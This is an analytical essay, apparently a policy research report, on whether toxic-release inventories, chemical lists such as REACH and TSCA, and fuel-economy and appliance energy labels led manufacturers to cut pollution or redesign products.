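When the inventory began, few limits applied specifically to toxic releases. In two decades the EPA had set standards for only seven toxic air pollutants. But many plants faced limits on ordinary air and water pollution, and toxic chemicals often leave a factory through the same chimneys and drains.

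Reported releases fell by 37 percent in the first five years and by only 10 percent in the next five. EPA officials said the decline slowed because factories had made the cheap, quick changes first, while new processes and products cost more and took longer. They also said the booming economy of the 1990s had raised production. The timing is a reason to doubt that redesign caused most of the early fall, since new processes should have contributed most later.

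### How much of the fall was real?

A plant can report a lower release because it has changed how it estimates releases. *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 1999) cites an EPA study of early reports in which the three most common reasons for a reported reduction were lower production, new estimation methods and source reduction. The paper also points out that a dishonest firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate its progress when it could understate its releases from the start. But an honest firm can still report a false reduction. If it first assumes that 5 percent of a solvent escapes, and later measures the loss at 2 percent, its reported release falls by more than half although its actual release hasn't changed.

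*Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) reports on a telephone survey about whether plants' reductions had actually happened. According to Harrison and Antweiler's summary, more than half of the reported reductions in production-related waste were "paper reductions". For example, some plants had reclassified a waste stream so that they no longer had to report it.

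This survey finding weakens claims about waste prevention, which is closer to design, more than claims about releases. Production-related waste includes everything a plant recycles, burns for energy or treats, and only about a tenth of it is released into the environment. Suppose a factory collects used solvent, cleans it and pumps it back into the same tank. If the factory reclassifies the used solvent from waste to part of the process, its waste figure drops sharply, but its release figure doesn't change. The finding therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the 46 percent fall was false.

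The reporting threshold can also create false reductions. For example, a plant might use 10,400 pounds of a chemical one year and release 3,000 pounds. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year, it falls below the threshold and stops reporting. Its actual release has probably fallen by about 5 percent, but its release in the inventory has fallen to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate how much such thresholds distort conclusions about environmental performance, and an EPA summary of related research calls the possible bias significant.

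Other checks are more reassuring. An enforcement drive in Minnesota found many firms that had failed to report, but they were mostly small polluters and hardly affected the totals. By the mid-1990s, more than 80 percent of the plants in an EPA survey were using an appropriate estimation method. But an appropriate method can still give a poor estimate, and the EPA inspected only about 3 percent of reports each year. Releases almost certainly fell, but the exact size of the drop is unknown.

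Some of the real fall in releases also came from companies sending their waste elsewhere. Harrison and Antweiler cite research by Khanna and colleagues on chemical companies, whose direct releases declined while the total of releases and waste sent away for disposal did not. Khanna and colleagues concluded that falling share prices had led the companies to send their waste off site instead of releasing it on site.

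### Ordinary regulation and the Canadian test

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so researchers can't compare the trends before and after the inventory began. Instead, they estimate how much of the later fall in reported releases remains after accounting for other explanations. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) does this for oil refineries by linking their inventory reports to confidential census records of each plant's inputs, products and spending on pollution control.

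The refineries had become much cleaner, but not by replacing listed chemicals among their inputs or changing what they made. Their toxic air releases rose and fell with their emissions of ordinary pollutants, and were lower where they spent more on controlling those pollutants. Benzene, for example, is toxic and is also one of the organic vapours that form smog, so a refinery that seals a tank to comply with a smog rule also keeps the benzene in, whether or not anyone reads the inventory.

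Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed, most probably because state and local governments used the figures to regulate more strictly. The study also casts doubt on investors as a cause. Earlier researchers had treated each company's share-price fall as independent, but every company's figures came out on the same day, so other news could have moved all the shares together. After a correction for this, oil companies' shares showed no significant fall.

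Refineries redesigned parts of their processes in these years, but *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* (Bui 2012) traces the changes to federal rules on the content of fuel rather than to the inventory. From 1989, limits on how readily gasoline evaporates led refiners to blend in less butane, which is not on the inventory's list. To make up the lost volume and octane, they used more crude oil and relied more on catalytic cracking and alkylation, two processes that release pollutants such as ammonia and cyanide. By 1992, at least 33 refineries had facilities to make the oxygen-rich additives that new winter fuel rules required. Some of these changes could have increased toxic releases. Removing the directly regulated chemicals from the data does not separate the inventory's effect from that of the fuel rules, because a rule that changes a process can also alter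 releases of chemicals it does not cover.

Canada's National Pollutant Release Inventory, which began in 1993, provides a second test. It covered about 2,300 plants, whose on-site releases had fallen by 30 percent by 1998. Harrison and Antweiler found that, among plants that reported in both years, ten accounted for 73 percent of the fall, and a single paint-pigment factory in Quebec, Kronos Canada, accounted for about half. Kronos had changed its process, but only after the federal and provincial governments took enforcement action against it in the early 1990s. Many of the other large reductions came from pulp and paper mills, the one industry that faced new national discharge rules in this period. Excluding Kronos and the mills, on-site releases rose by 7 percent.

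That 7 percent shows that the headline reduction is poor evidence that disclosure cut releases, but it is not an estimate of the inventory's effect. The remaining plants might have increased their releases further if they had not had to publish them, and there are no earlier figures to show whether their releases were already rising or falling.

The Canadian figures also show how a total in pounds can mislead. Releases to surface water fell by 85 percent, while releases to air rose by 13 percent, disposal on land by 34 percent and underground injection by 77 percent. When Harrison and Antweiler weighted each chemical by a score for its long-term danger to human health, the 30 percent fall became a 9 percent rise, and the weighted amount sent off site more than tripled. The scores are rough and don't account for how many people come into contact with a chemical, but the change from a fall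 to a rise is worrying. A plant manager who only wants a lower total will cut whichever chemical is cheapest to cut per pound, which may be the least harmful one on the list.

### From the inventory to the limits of 1990

Disclosure and regulation can both be part of the explanation, because published figures can lead to regulation. According to Graham and Miller, the National Research Council concluded in the mid-1980s that the United States had no coherent national picture of where key toxic chemicals went. The first inventory supplied part of that picture, reporting emissions of more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year. The EPA cited that figure when it explained why the country needed the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990.

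The amendments listed 189 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to set standards for each industry that emitted large amounts of them. Congress had other reasons to act. Regulating one chemical at a time had been slow, and a different approach to water pollution, based on the technology available to each industry, seemed to have worked in the 1980s. These two experiences explain the law's form, while the inventory helped show how large the problem was. It is unknown whether Congress would have passed similar limits without the data.

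The new law makes the inventory's own effect harder to isolate. The EPA named the industries it would regulate in 1992 and issued most of the early standards from 1994 onwards. Releases fell fastest from 1988 to 1993, before most of the standards were issued but when companies knew or suspected they were coming. Harrison and Antweiler cite work by Khanna and Damon, which found that the expected air rules and possible liability for contaminated land were among the most significant influences on releases of 17 high-priority chemicals.

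The EPA had chosen these 17 chemicals for a voluntary programme called 33/50. In 1991 it began asking thousands of companies to cut their releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, and releases passed the second target a year early. All 17 were also on the 1990 list of hazardous air pollutants, so companies that volunteered were often just making early cuts that they expected the law to require later.

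Even these limits did not require new technology. For existing plants, the EPA based each standard on the average performance of the cleanest 12 percent in the industry. This spreads the best current practice to other plants, as do the comparisons between neighbouring plants in the greenhouse gas data. A plant could often comply by fitting equipment that captures or destroys the pollutant, without changing its process.

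### The near-total fall in circuit boards

American makers of printed circuit boards, which connect the components in almost every electronic device, had one of the largest reported reductions in toxic releases. Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, found that their releases fell by more than 96 percent between 1988 and 2003. Releases per board fell by about 87 percent, from 0.03 pounds to 0.004 pounds. The larger fall in total releases implies that American factories were also making fewer boards by 2003, after a slump in electronics and years of production moving to Asia.

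Dirtier plants were also more likely to drop out of the data. Plants that had left by 2003 started with about three times the releases of those that remained. The inventory doesn't record whether a missing plant closed, shrank below ten employees or fell below the threshold for a chemical. Only 24 of the 597 plants reported throughout, and their releases fell by 82.7 percent. Dropout can't explain that fall, but these plants are probably unusual.

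Air pollution rules explain part of the pattern. Bui and Helgeson found much lower toxic releases in counties that failed to meet national air standards, where the rules are stricter. They estimate that releases there would have been 125 to 245 percent higher without those rules. But plants in the less regulated counties caught up. Their average air releases fell from about 47,000 pounds in 1990 to 1,700 in 2003, while the average in the stricter counties fell from 11,000 to 1,900. Bui and Helgeson take this as a sign that disclosure alone could eventually have produced similar reductions.

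This is the study's best evidence for disclosure, but the comparison is weak. The 1990 average for the less regulated counties comes from only 17 plants, and the group changed from year to year, so a few dirty plants could have changed the average a lot. Another possible cause is the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement that was phasing out ozone-depleting solvents in the same years. The electronics industry used these solvents to clean circuit boards, and Bui and Helgeson did not test for the effect of the phase-out separately.

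State governments had an effect too. In states without extra rules, each step down the ranking of board makers from dirtiest to cleanest was associated with about 2,000 pounds less in releases. In states that had set numerical goals for reducing toxic releases, the difference was only about 325 pounds. Most of these goals carried no penalties, and Bui and Helgeson suggest that firms feared stricter rules if they stood out. In Canada, by contrast, plants whose chemicals the government had declared toxic but not yet regulated did much less to cut releases than plants already under regulation. Harrison and Antweiler note that Canadian regulators have preferred negotiation to lawsuits, so their threats may have carried less weight.

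None of this shows how the board makers achieved their reductions. Most of their toxic releases come from repeated cleaning steps, and a plant can reduce these releases by switching to water-based cleaners, using less solvent or trapping the vapour. Bui and Helgeson say the basic manufacturing process stayed fairly stable for decades while the equipment changed dramatically, but they don't link the new equipment to the inventory. The clearest redesign they mention, the move to lead-free solder, followed bans on sales in the European Union and Japan.

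### What factories changed

The source reduction reports are more direct evidence on design. In 1999 only about 23 percent of manufacturing plants reported any source reduction project, and the most common kinds were changes in operating procedures and process modifications. According to Graham and Miller, releases fell by 28 percent between 1991 and 1999, while the waste that plants treated rose by 24 percent, the waste they recycled rose by 12 percent, and total waste rose by 5 percent. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxics Release Inventory Shows Need For Pollution Prevention* (1998) similarly attributes the decline in releases to "end of pipe" controls.

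But manufacturing output grew by 48 percent over the same period, so waste per unit of output fell by about 29 percent. Some of this drop may be due to cleaner processes, to reductions that existed only on paper, like those Natan and Miller found, or to faster growth in industries that never produced much toxic waste.

In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues studied 334,000 source reduction projects carried out at 21,550 plants between 1991 and 2012. Using difference-in-differences, they found that releases of the chemical a project targeted fell in the year of the project by 16 percent relative to other chemicals at the same plant, and by 9 percent relative to the same chemical at other plants in the industry. Releases had followed parallel trends before the projects began, and the reductions lasted at least five years. Total waste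 fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that the plants were not simply installing better treatment at the same time.

The gap between 16 and 9 percent may be a sign of substitution. If a plant replaces one listed solvent with another, the within-plant comparison counts the swap twice. Leakage causes the same error. Neither comparison can show a switch to an unlisted chemical.

The EPA's *Measuring the Impact of Source Reduction* extends the analysis to 2021 and 470,000 projects. The results depend heavily on the kind of source reduction, and not every kind is a design change.

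| Kind of project | Fall in releases in the first year | Design change? |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting or modifying materials | 20% | Usually |
| Modifying the product | 12% | Usually |
| Modifying the process or equipment | 8% | Sometimes |
| Operating practices and training | 5% | No |
| Managing inventory and materials | 4% | No |

Ranson and colleagues find that the projects that reduced releases most also seem to be the more complex and expensive ones. They estimate that without any source reduction, plants would have released 52 to 61 billion pounds of toxic chemicals between 1991 and 2012, instead of 47 billion. Redesign is therefore part of the reason factories became cleaner, although the difference also reflects training and better housekeeping.

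But the study cannot show that the inventory caused the redesigns. Every plant in it had to report, so comparing plants with and without projects measures the effect of a project, not the effect of disclosure. A factory may have replaced a solvent because of its published figures, an air rule, a worker's complaint or the solvent's price.

In EPA's proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Kraft, Abel and Stephan studied 11,353 plants from 1991 to 1997. States with more members of conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants that cut their releases to plants that increased them. The same approach explained little about which states' plants cut the waste they produced. If conservation groups were the source of pressure, that pressure may have led plants to control what left the site more often than to change how they worked.

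### Did a duty to plan go further?

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that require plants to review how their processes use and lose toxic chemicals, then write down goals and procedures for reducing the risk. This goes beyond a measurement requirement, but it is not a limit, because each plant decides how much to aim to improve and by what methods.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without pollution-prevention planning laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their total releases by more and were more likely to carry out source reduction. Since plants in all states already had to report to the federal inventory, the difference reflects the effect of the planning laws beyond that of disclosure.

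Planning would plausibly do more than reporting releases to change how a process is designed. Managers who see from a release total that 5,000 pounds of solvent escaped can lower the figure by fitting a vapour trap. Engineers who review the process have to establish where the solvent enters, why the plant needs it and what could replace it. They may then discover that an earlier step leaves grease on the parts unnecessarily, and that without the grease they wouldn't need the solvent.

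Advice seems to help for the same reason. Bui and Helgeson found that in states that taught companies about pollution prevention without setting numerical goals, the dirtiest board makers made larger cuts in air releases, though not in total releases. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Toffel and Dowell report that after the government added chemicals to the list, plants near their company's headquarters or its other plants improved more than isolated ones, perhaps because they had easier access to expertise.

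Bennear's result is limited evidence of redesign, because source reduction includes training and stock control as well as new processes. A plant that has just written a plan may also be better at noticing and reporting projects, and states that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that comparing plants does not fully account for. The evidence that planning duties lead to more source reduction is still better than the evidence that release totals do, because Bennear could compare plants with and without the duty.

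The quantity a law makes plants report may matter as much as the planning requirement. Massachusetts, one of the early states, makes plants report how much of a toxic chemical they use as well as how much they release. A vapour trap on the chimney lowers the release but hardly changes the amount used, so to reduce use a plant has to waste less, make less or find another way to do the job. The EPA's summary of the threshold research also describes a theoretical model in which planning requirements are most likely to be cost-effective when plants differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure and regulators would need a great deal of information to write ordinary standards.

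## Did official lists of chemicals move industry to safer substances?

Toxics inventories record what factories release, but governments also keep lists of the substances themselves. These lists have pushed industry both toward and away from safer substances. American and European inventories from the 1970s and 1980s probably favored old chemicals over new ones, because lawmakers exempted listed chemicals from checks that new ones had to pass. Companies later cut their use of many substances on a European list of especially hazardous chemicals. However, the strongest evidence concerns the limits that can follow listing, rather than listing itself, and it rarely shows what companies used instead.

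### How an inventory protected old chemicals

In 1976 the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which required the EPA to compile an inventory of the industrial chemicals then on the market. The agency listed about 62,000 substances. According to the EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, nobody considered whether they were hazardous. Belton's *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* explains that a company wanting to sell any other chemical had to notify the agency and wait 90 days for a review.

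Europe also separated existing chemicals from new ones, with September 1981 as the cutoff. Companies declared 100,106 substances that were on the market that month, and these became the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances (EINECS). The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) describes how differently the law treated newer substances. Both inventories recorded which chemicals existed, not how harmful they were, but whether a chemical was listed determined which rules applied to it.

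| | Chemical on the inventory | New chemical |
|---|---|---|
| US check before sale, until 2016 | None | Notice and a 90-day review |
| US finding needed to restrict it | It "will" present an unreasonable risk | It "may" present an unreasonable risk |
| European tests before sale, from 1981 | None | Required above 10 kg a year |

Suppose a European paint maker uses an old solvent that nobody has tested, and a chemical company invents a replacement that it believes is less toxic. To sell more than a tonne a year, the company needs a basic set of tests, which the European Commission priced at about €85,000. If it sells two tonnes in the first year, testing adds €42.50 to the cost of every kilogram, an expense that the old solvent doesn't have.

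The tests may then show that the new solvent irritates the skin, so its drums need a warning label. The old solvent might be just as irritating, but its drums have no label because nobody has tested it. The paint maker could reasonably conclude that the old solvent is safer, a misunderstanding the EPA warned about. Under American law, officials worried about both solvents could also restrict the new one using data on chemicals with a similar structure, but they needed conclusive data to restrict the old one. A company that foresees these disadvantages may never develop the replacement.

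Officials also struggled to obtain data on old chemicals. European authorities could demand tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, and the European Commission conceded that such proof was almost impossible without test results. By 2001 the authorities had chosen about 140 old substances for full assessment, although old substances made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market. In Arthur's model, a newcomer already starts at a disadvantage because the older design has more adopters, and these rules increased that disadvantage.

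### Did fewer new chemicals reach the market?

The number of new chemicals in Europe fell from around 2,000 a year in the 1970s to about 200 a year, according to an article by Cordes from around 2000. The European Commission accepted that the burden of notification had hindered the development of "new and often safer chemicals". A maturing industry with fewer easy discoveries left may not fully explain the slowdown. The American industry was maturing too, yet Denison reports in *Raising the bar for chemical safety will spur, not stifle, innovation* that nearly 20,000 new chemicals entered the US market while about 4,000 entered the European one.

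That comparison probably overstates the gap. Joseph Guth, a patent lawyer who commented on Denison's article, pointed out that the American figure counts notices to the EPA, and that companies were probably selling far fewer of these chemicals. Guth also estimated that 92 percent of the highest-volume chemicals used in the United States in 2010 had been on the market when TSCA passed. This fits the idea that the inventory helped keep old products in use, but many bulk chemicals are basic ingredients that industry would have kept using under any law.

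It is harder to tell whether the missing chemicals would have been safer. Charles Auer, who had headed the EPA office that reviews chemicals and helped evaluate more than 10,000 of them, replied to Denison that most new chemicals are modest improvements on existing ones. The EPA had restricted 8 percent of new chemicals, and companies had withdrawn another 5 percent, often because the agency was proposing restrictions. In one case, reviewers encouraged companies to replace one family of glycol ether solvents with another.

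Denison's evidence suggests the opposite. European tests found at least one dangerous property in about 70 percent of new substances, and some carbon nanotubes, a new material, damaged the lungs of test animals much as asbestos does. Neither side could properly compare new chemicals with old ones, because most old chemicals had no equivalent tests and 85 percent of American notices for new ones contained no health data. The rules probably kept some safer chemicals off the market, but nobody knows how many.

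### Was the counting to blame?

Defenders of measurement can argue that the bias came from the rules attached to the inventories, not from the inventories themselves. A comparison of Europe and the United States supports this. Both kept an inventory and exempted the chemicals on it, but Europe required tests of new chemicals, while American law barred the EPA from requiring a minimum set of data. If listing alone had discouraged new chemicals, it should have done so about as much in the United States as in Europe.

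Reformers on both sides of the Atlantic therefore kept their inventories but changed the rules. Denison argued for demanding data on old chemicals while continuing to demand it on new ones. The European Union did this with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals that took effect in 2007. Companies must now register any substance, old or new, once they make or import a tonne of it a year, so very small quantities of a new chemical no longer need the tests that used to start at 10 kg.

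The American reform of 2016 gave the EPA a timetable for evaluating old chemicals, but also required it to make a formal decision on the risk of every new one. In 2018 the EPA raised the fee for a large company's notice from $2,500 to $16,000. Belton reports that some in the industry now wonder whether the reform has become a barrier to new substances.

The reply is right about the cause, but it slightly understates the role of the inventories. Lawmakers can exempt existing products only if they can tell which products already exist, and an official list settles that. An inventory that begins as a neutral record can therefore later determine which products are exempt.

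### A list that warns of a limit

REACH also created two lists meant to drive hazardous substances out of use. The Candidate List names substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, harm reproduction or build up in the body. A national government or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) proposes a substance, and anyone can comment for 45 days before officials decide. The first proposals came in June 2008. Companies may still sell a listed substance, but suppliers must give their customers safety information, answer consumers' questions and tell ECHA about certain products that contain it.

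The Authorisation List limits how companies can use a substance. After the substance's "sunset date", a company needs permission for each specific use, unless the law exempts that use. Applying costs an average of about €200,000 per use, according to ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021). ECHA had received no applications for almost half of the substances on the list. Companies have time to redesign a product, because phase-out comes an average of about seven years after identification, according to *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children*.

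Every substance on the Authorisation List must first appear on the Candidate List, so a company that sees its solvent on the Candidate List knows that a limit may follow. The Candidate List is therefore a good example of disclosure combined with a credible threat of limits, which makes it a poor test of the effect of information alone.

### What happened to the listed substances?

Between 2010 and 2021, the volume of substances subject to authorisation fell by 45 percent across the European Union, according to the European Environment Agency. Volumes of five phthalates, which soften plastic, fell by 90 percent. The agency doesn't claim that regulation caused the whole decline, and the overall fall is 20 percent after adjusting for when each substance began to need authorisation.

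ECHA tried to isolate the effect of the Authorisation List using a Swedish register of chemical products. Its researchers followed 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. By the end, all of them were on the Candidate List, and 36 had also moved to the Authorisation List. The researchers compared those 36 with a weighted mix of the others, choosing the weights so that the mix had followed the same path before the move. For example, suppose a mix of two-thirds substance Y and one-third substance Z rose and fell with substance X for ten years. If X then goes on the Authorisation List and falls by 40 percent while the mix stays level, the estimated effect is a 40 percent drop.

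On average, Authorisation listing reduced the volumes of listed substances in Sweden by 41 percent, and ECHA puts the reduction at about 40 percent five years after listing. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 64 percent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The researchers reran the analysis as if each listing had happened three years earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that volumes of the listed substances were already falling faster than those of the comparison group.

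Because the comparison substances were also candidates for authorisation, the result mostly measures the limit's effect beyond that of the earlier warning. The result could be too high if companies replaced X with Y, since the comparison would count the switch twice. ECHA also notes that Swedish consumers may have kept buying foreign goods containing the substances or made with them. In that case, some of the use would have moved abroad.

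The evidence for the Candidate List is weaker. ECHA studied what factories released into wastewater from 2007 to 2017, comparing three listed chemicals or groups of chemicals with unlisted substances. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane fell by about 66 percent relative to a mix of unlisted substances. The other two results were unreliable. For octylphenols, no mix of unlisted substances matched the trend before listing. Releases of nonylphenols fell sharply, but not until two years after listing, and the result failed a check against unlisted substances. Even the 1,2-dichloroethane result doesn't establish a design change, because factories can also cut releases by treating their wastewater, and ECHA didn't account for other regulations.

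### Did the fall begin before listing?

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP* (2019) suggests that companies often acted much earlier. It covers the 43 entries on the Authorisation List in late 2018. For these, it compares volumes in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland with three dates: when officials first classified a substance as seriously hazardous, when it joined the Candidate List and when it joined the Authorisation List.

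Volumes generally fell, but many fell before Candidate listing. Use of some nonylphenol compounds, for example, was close to zero in all four countries before the first of the three dates. In Sweden and Finland, use of strontium chromate fell before Candidate listing, continued to fall afterwards and reached zero once the substance was on the Authorisation List. The Danish agency concluded that it couldn't rank the three steps by importance. Its data contain gaps and errors, it had no comparison group, and for some substances the dates were only a year or two apart.

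The early declines don't show that information alone changed what companies did, either. European law already banned cancer-causing substances in consumer products, and workplace rules required employers to replace them where possible. Nordic governments had also been discouraging many of these chemicals for decades. Companies that acted before REACH may have been responding to those limits or expecting more.

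Companies credit the Candidate List with more influence. In a 2017 survey by the consultancy EFTEC, summarised by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, 43 percent of 56 respondents named Candidate listing as the most important legal incentive to replace a substance. Only 7 percent named the move to the Authorisation List. But an Austrian study from the same year found no visible effect of Candidate listing on the volumes of selected substances, except for four lead compounds. Both findings could be right if listing prompts companies to start looking for a replacement that takes years to introduce. The survey respondents may also have been thinking of the threat of a limit rather than the duty to inform.

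Another survey in the Danish summary comes closer to measuring changes in design. Among companies affected by a Candidate listing, about 30 percent had started looking for alternative formulations and about 9 percent had begun developing new substances. In interviews, industry representatives said that companies mostly responded in the short term by switching to known substances that were less hazardous but performed less well. Such switches change the design but mostly spread existing alternatives. The European Commission's 2018 review of REACH found little evidence that chemicals law had produced fundamentally new technologies.

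### Listing what nobody makes

A list cannot move companies away from a substance they don't use. *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2022) found that no company in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) was making or importing 144 of the 303 substances on the Candidate List. Companies had either stopped before listing or never started. On the Authorisation List, 36 of the 86 substances had no registered maker or importer.

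Coria and colleagues compared the Candidate List with all 22,425 chemicals registered under REACH. A higher hazard score made listing more likely, but the number of countries that made or imported a substance mattered even more. The odds of listing were about 520 times lower if every country did so than if none did. The researchers suspect that governments chose "low-hanging fruit", well-studied chemicals that no industry would defend. They can't prove this, because they observed which chemicals officials listed but not how officials chose them.

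Such listings may still be useful. Coria (2019), in *Political Economy of Listing of Substances of Very High Concern*, points out that they can stop a company from replacing one hazardous substance with another that Europe doesn't yet use. Phthalates are the main example. If officials listed only the phthalates in current production, a plastics maker could switch to an unlisted one, which would probably cost less than a plant-based softener. Germany proposed several phthalates for listing, and German companies had invested in phthalate-free softeners, so both the country's commercial interests and its safety case favored listing them.

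### Replacing one hazard with another

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency warns that a fall in the volume of a listed substance doesn't necessarily mean less risk, and uses the flame retardant TCEP as an example. TCEP, a chlorinated phosphate, appears to have replaced several brominated flame retardants for a time in the Nordic countries after they faced bans or official scrutiny. Officials then classified TCEP as toxic to reproduction, put it on the Candidate List in 2010 and moved it to the Authorisation List in 2012.

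A company under pressure to drop a chemical usually wants a replacement that works in its existing equipment and recipe. A close chemical relative is often the easiest choice, but it may share the hazard and look safer only because researchers have studied it less. The volume of the listed substance falls whether or not the replacement is safer, so ECHA's Swedish estimate cannot show whether companies switched to water-based paint or to a similar solvent that officials will list ten years later.

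Koch and Ashford (2006), in *Rethinking the role of information in chemicals policy*, trace the problem to the kind of information governments collect. Regulators spend years establishing exactly how dangerous the current chemical is, and only then ask what could replace it. Koch and Ashford argue that this knowledge doesn't by itself reduce risk or stimulate invention. They want officials and companies to look for safer inputs, products and processes at the same time, and to compare the options roughly instead of assessing one hazard exhaustively. A rough comparison can be wrong, but it requires someone to examine the replacement before the industry adopts it.

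### Minnesota's PFAS reports

Minnesota is combining a product inventory with a ban. A 2023 state law requires manufacturers to report products with intentionally added PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that make goods non-stick, stain-resistant or waterproof. The law banned PFAS in eleven kinds of product, including cookware and cosmetics, from January 2025. From 2032 it will ban them in almost all other products unless the state decides a particular use is unavoidable.

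The first reports were due in January 2026, but the state postponed them to the second half of the year. They can provide a baseline for which products contain PFAS and what the chemicals do there, but a single round of reports can't show whether manufacturers are changing their designs. Even with later rounds, it will be hard to separate the effect of reporting from that of the ban. A manufacturer that removes PFAS from a jacket in 2029 may have learned from its own report where the chemicals were, but it will also have known since 2023 that it had to remove them by 2032 or get an exemption.

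## Did fuel-economy and energy labels change what manufacturers designed?

Inventories and chemical lists mostly inform regulators and other companies. Labels on cars and appliances show a measurement to buyers as they choose, so they should be the form of public disclosure most likely to change designs through sales. The most useful evidence comes from American air conditioners and water heaters. After labels appeared, manufacturers seem to have responded more strongly to energy prices, but mainly by offering efficient models they already knew how to build. Carmakers redesigned their products far more, but fuel prices, limits and taxes probably explain most of that, and some of the changes improved test results more than they improved the cars.

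### American cars got labels and limits in the same act

In August 1973, two months before the Arab oil embargo, the EPA asked carmakers to put fuel-economy labels on their 1974 models. *The Gas Hog an Endangered Species?* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) reports that several European manufacturers whose cars had scored well welcomed the idea, while Ford objected that driving styles vary too much for accurate predictions. An EPA official then hinted that buyers would draw their own conclusions from a missing label. By 12 September, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and eight foreign manufacturers, which together had about 90 percent of the US new-car market, had agreed to take part. Producing the figures was straightforward because the EPA was already testing cars from every manufacturer for exhaust pollution, according to its history of the programme.

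Congress made the labels compulsory in December 1975, after world oil prices had tripled. The same act, *Public Law 94-163* (1975), set minimums for the average fuel economy of each manufacturer's new cars.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Model year 1974 | Most carmakers start labelling voluntarily |
| 22 December 1975 | Congress requires labels and sets fleet limits |
| March 1976 | Labels become compulsory on many of the remaining 1976 models |
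| Model year 1977 | Labels become compulsory on all new cars |
| Model year 1978 | The first fleet limit applies, at 18 miles per gallon |
| Model year 1985 | The limit reaches 27.5 miles per gallon |

Labels therefore became compulsory about a year and a half before the first limit applied, and the law never required labels without also scheduling limits. The penalty for missing a limit was $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon, so a company that sold a million cars and fell short by one mile per gallon would owe $50 million. Since a new car takes three or four years to design, engineers had probably settled the main features of most 1977 models before Congress acted.

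The voluntary period was slightly longer, but it is no better as a test. Fuel prices rose sharply within months of the first labels, so buyers had reason to want economical cars with or without a label. Nearly the whole market was also labelled, so there is no similar group of unlabelled cars for comparison.

The change in the cars is clearer than its cause. In *Why CAFE Worked*, Greene reports that the fuel economy of American passenger cars nearly doubled between 1975 and 1984, and credits most of the gain to the fleet limits, officially called Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE). Much of the improvement came from engineering rather than from smaller cars. A typical 1975 car weighed 4,000 pounds and got 15 miles per gallon. Greene cites a calculation that a car of the same weight built with mid-1990s technology would get 25.

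An earlier statistical study, *CAFE or Price?* (Greene, 1990), used data on individual manufacturers from 1978 to 1989 to compare the effects of the limits and gasoline prices. It found that the limits were perhaps twice as important as prices. It didn't estimate the effect of labels separately, and could hardly have done so, because every car in the data had a label.

### Why a label may not move a car designer

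Greene argues that a label would have done little by itself, because fuel economy is worth less to a buyer than it seems. A more efficient car saves fuel but costs more to buy, and over a wide range the savings and the higher price roughly cancel out. Using the car industry's own cost data, Greene calculates that the net value to the buyer of a small car changes by less than $100 across a range of about five miles per gallon. At the time, $100 was about 0.5% of the price of an average new car.

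Buyers also have to do a lot of work to use the label. The 1996 Ford Taurus was rated at 20 miles per gallon in the city and 29 on the highway. A driver who does 55 percent of their miles in the city has to divide those miles by 20 and the rest by 29, add the results to get the gallons used, and divide the total miles by that number. The answer is 23.25 miles per gallon, while averaging the two ratings gives 24.5. The driver then has to guess future fuel prices and work out how much of the car's price is due to its efficiency, which no label shows.

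A manufacturer that improves fuel economy alone risks much more than it is likely to gain. A gain of ten miles per gallon requires a new engine and transmission, a new body and many smaller changes, and buyers may dislike the result. A 1 percent price increase cuts a model's sales by about 5 percent if rivals' prices stay the same, but the same increase on every new car cuts total sales by only about 1 percent. A fuel-economy limit makes all manufacturers redesign at once, so none has to raise prices alone.

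Greene was defending the limits against their critics, and the argument depends on the price of fuel. The small-car calculation uses gasoline at about $1.50 a gallon. When fuel prices jump, an efficient car's savings grow faster than its extra cost, and buyers may begin to act on a figure they once ignored. A label should therefore matter most when what it measures is becoming expensive, and appliances can be used to test this.

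### Appliances had labels first

For appliances, Congress chose a different order, requiring labels before any efficiency limits. The 1975 act required the Federal Trade Commission to mandate labels showing an appliance's yearly running cost or another useful measure of its energy use. It also required officials to set targets for 1980 that would make the main household appliances at least 20 percent more efficient overall than in 1972. Manufacturers had to report their progress. If a product looked likely to miss its target, officials had to consider a limit, but they could impose one only if they judged that labels would probably not be enough. No limit could take effect until the product had carried labels for 18 months.

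Energy labels became compulsory on room air conditioners and water heaters in May 1980. Federal efficiency limits for both took effect in January 1990, under a law passed in 1987, so for almost ten years the labels applied without federal limits.

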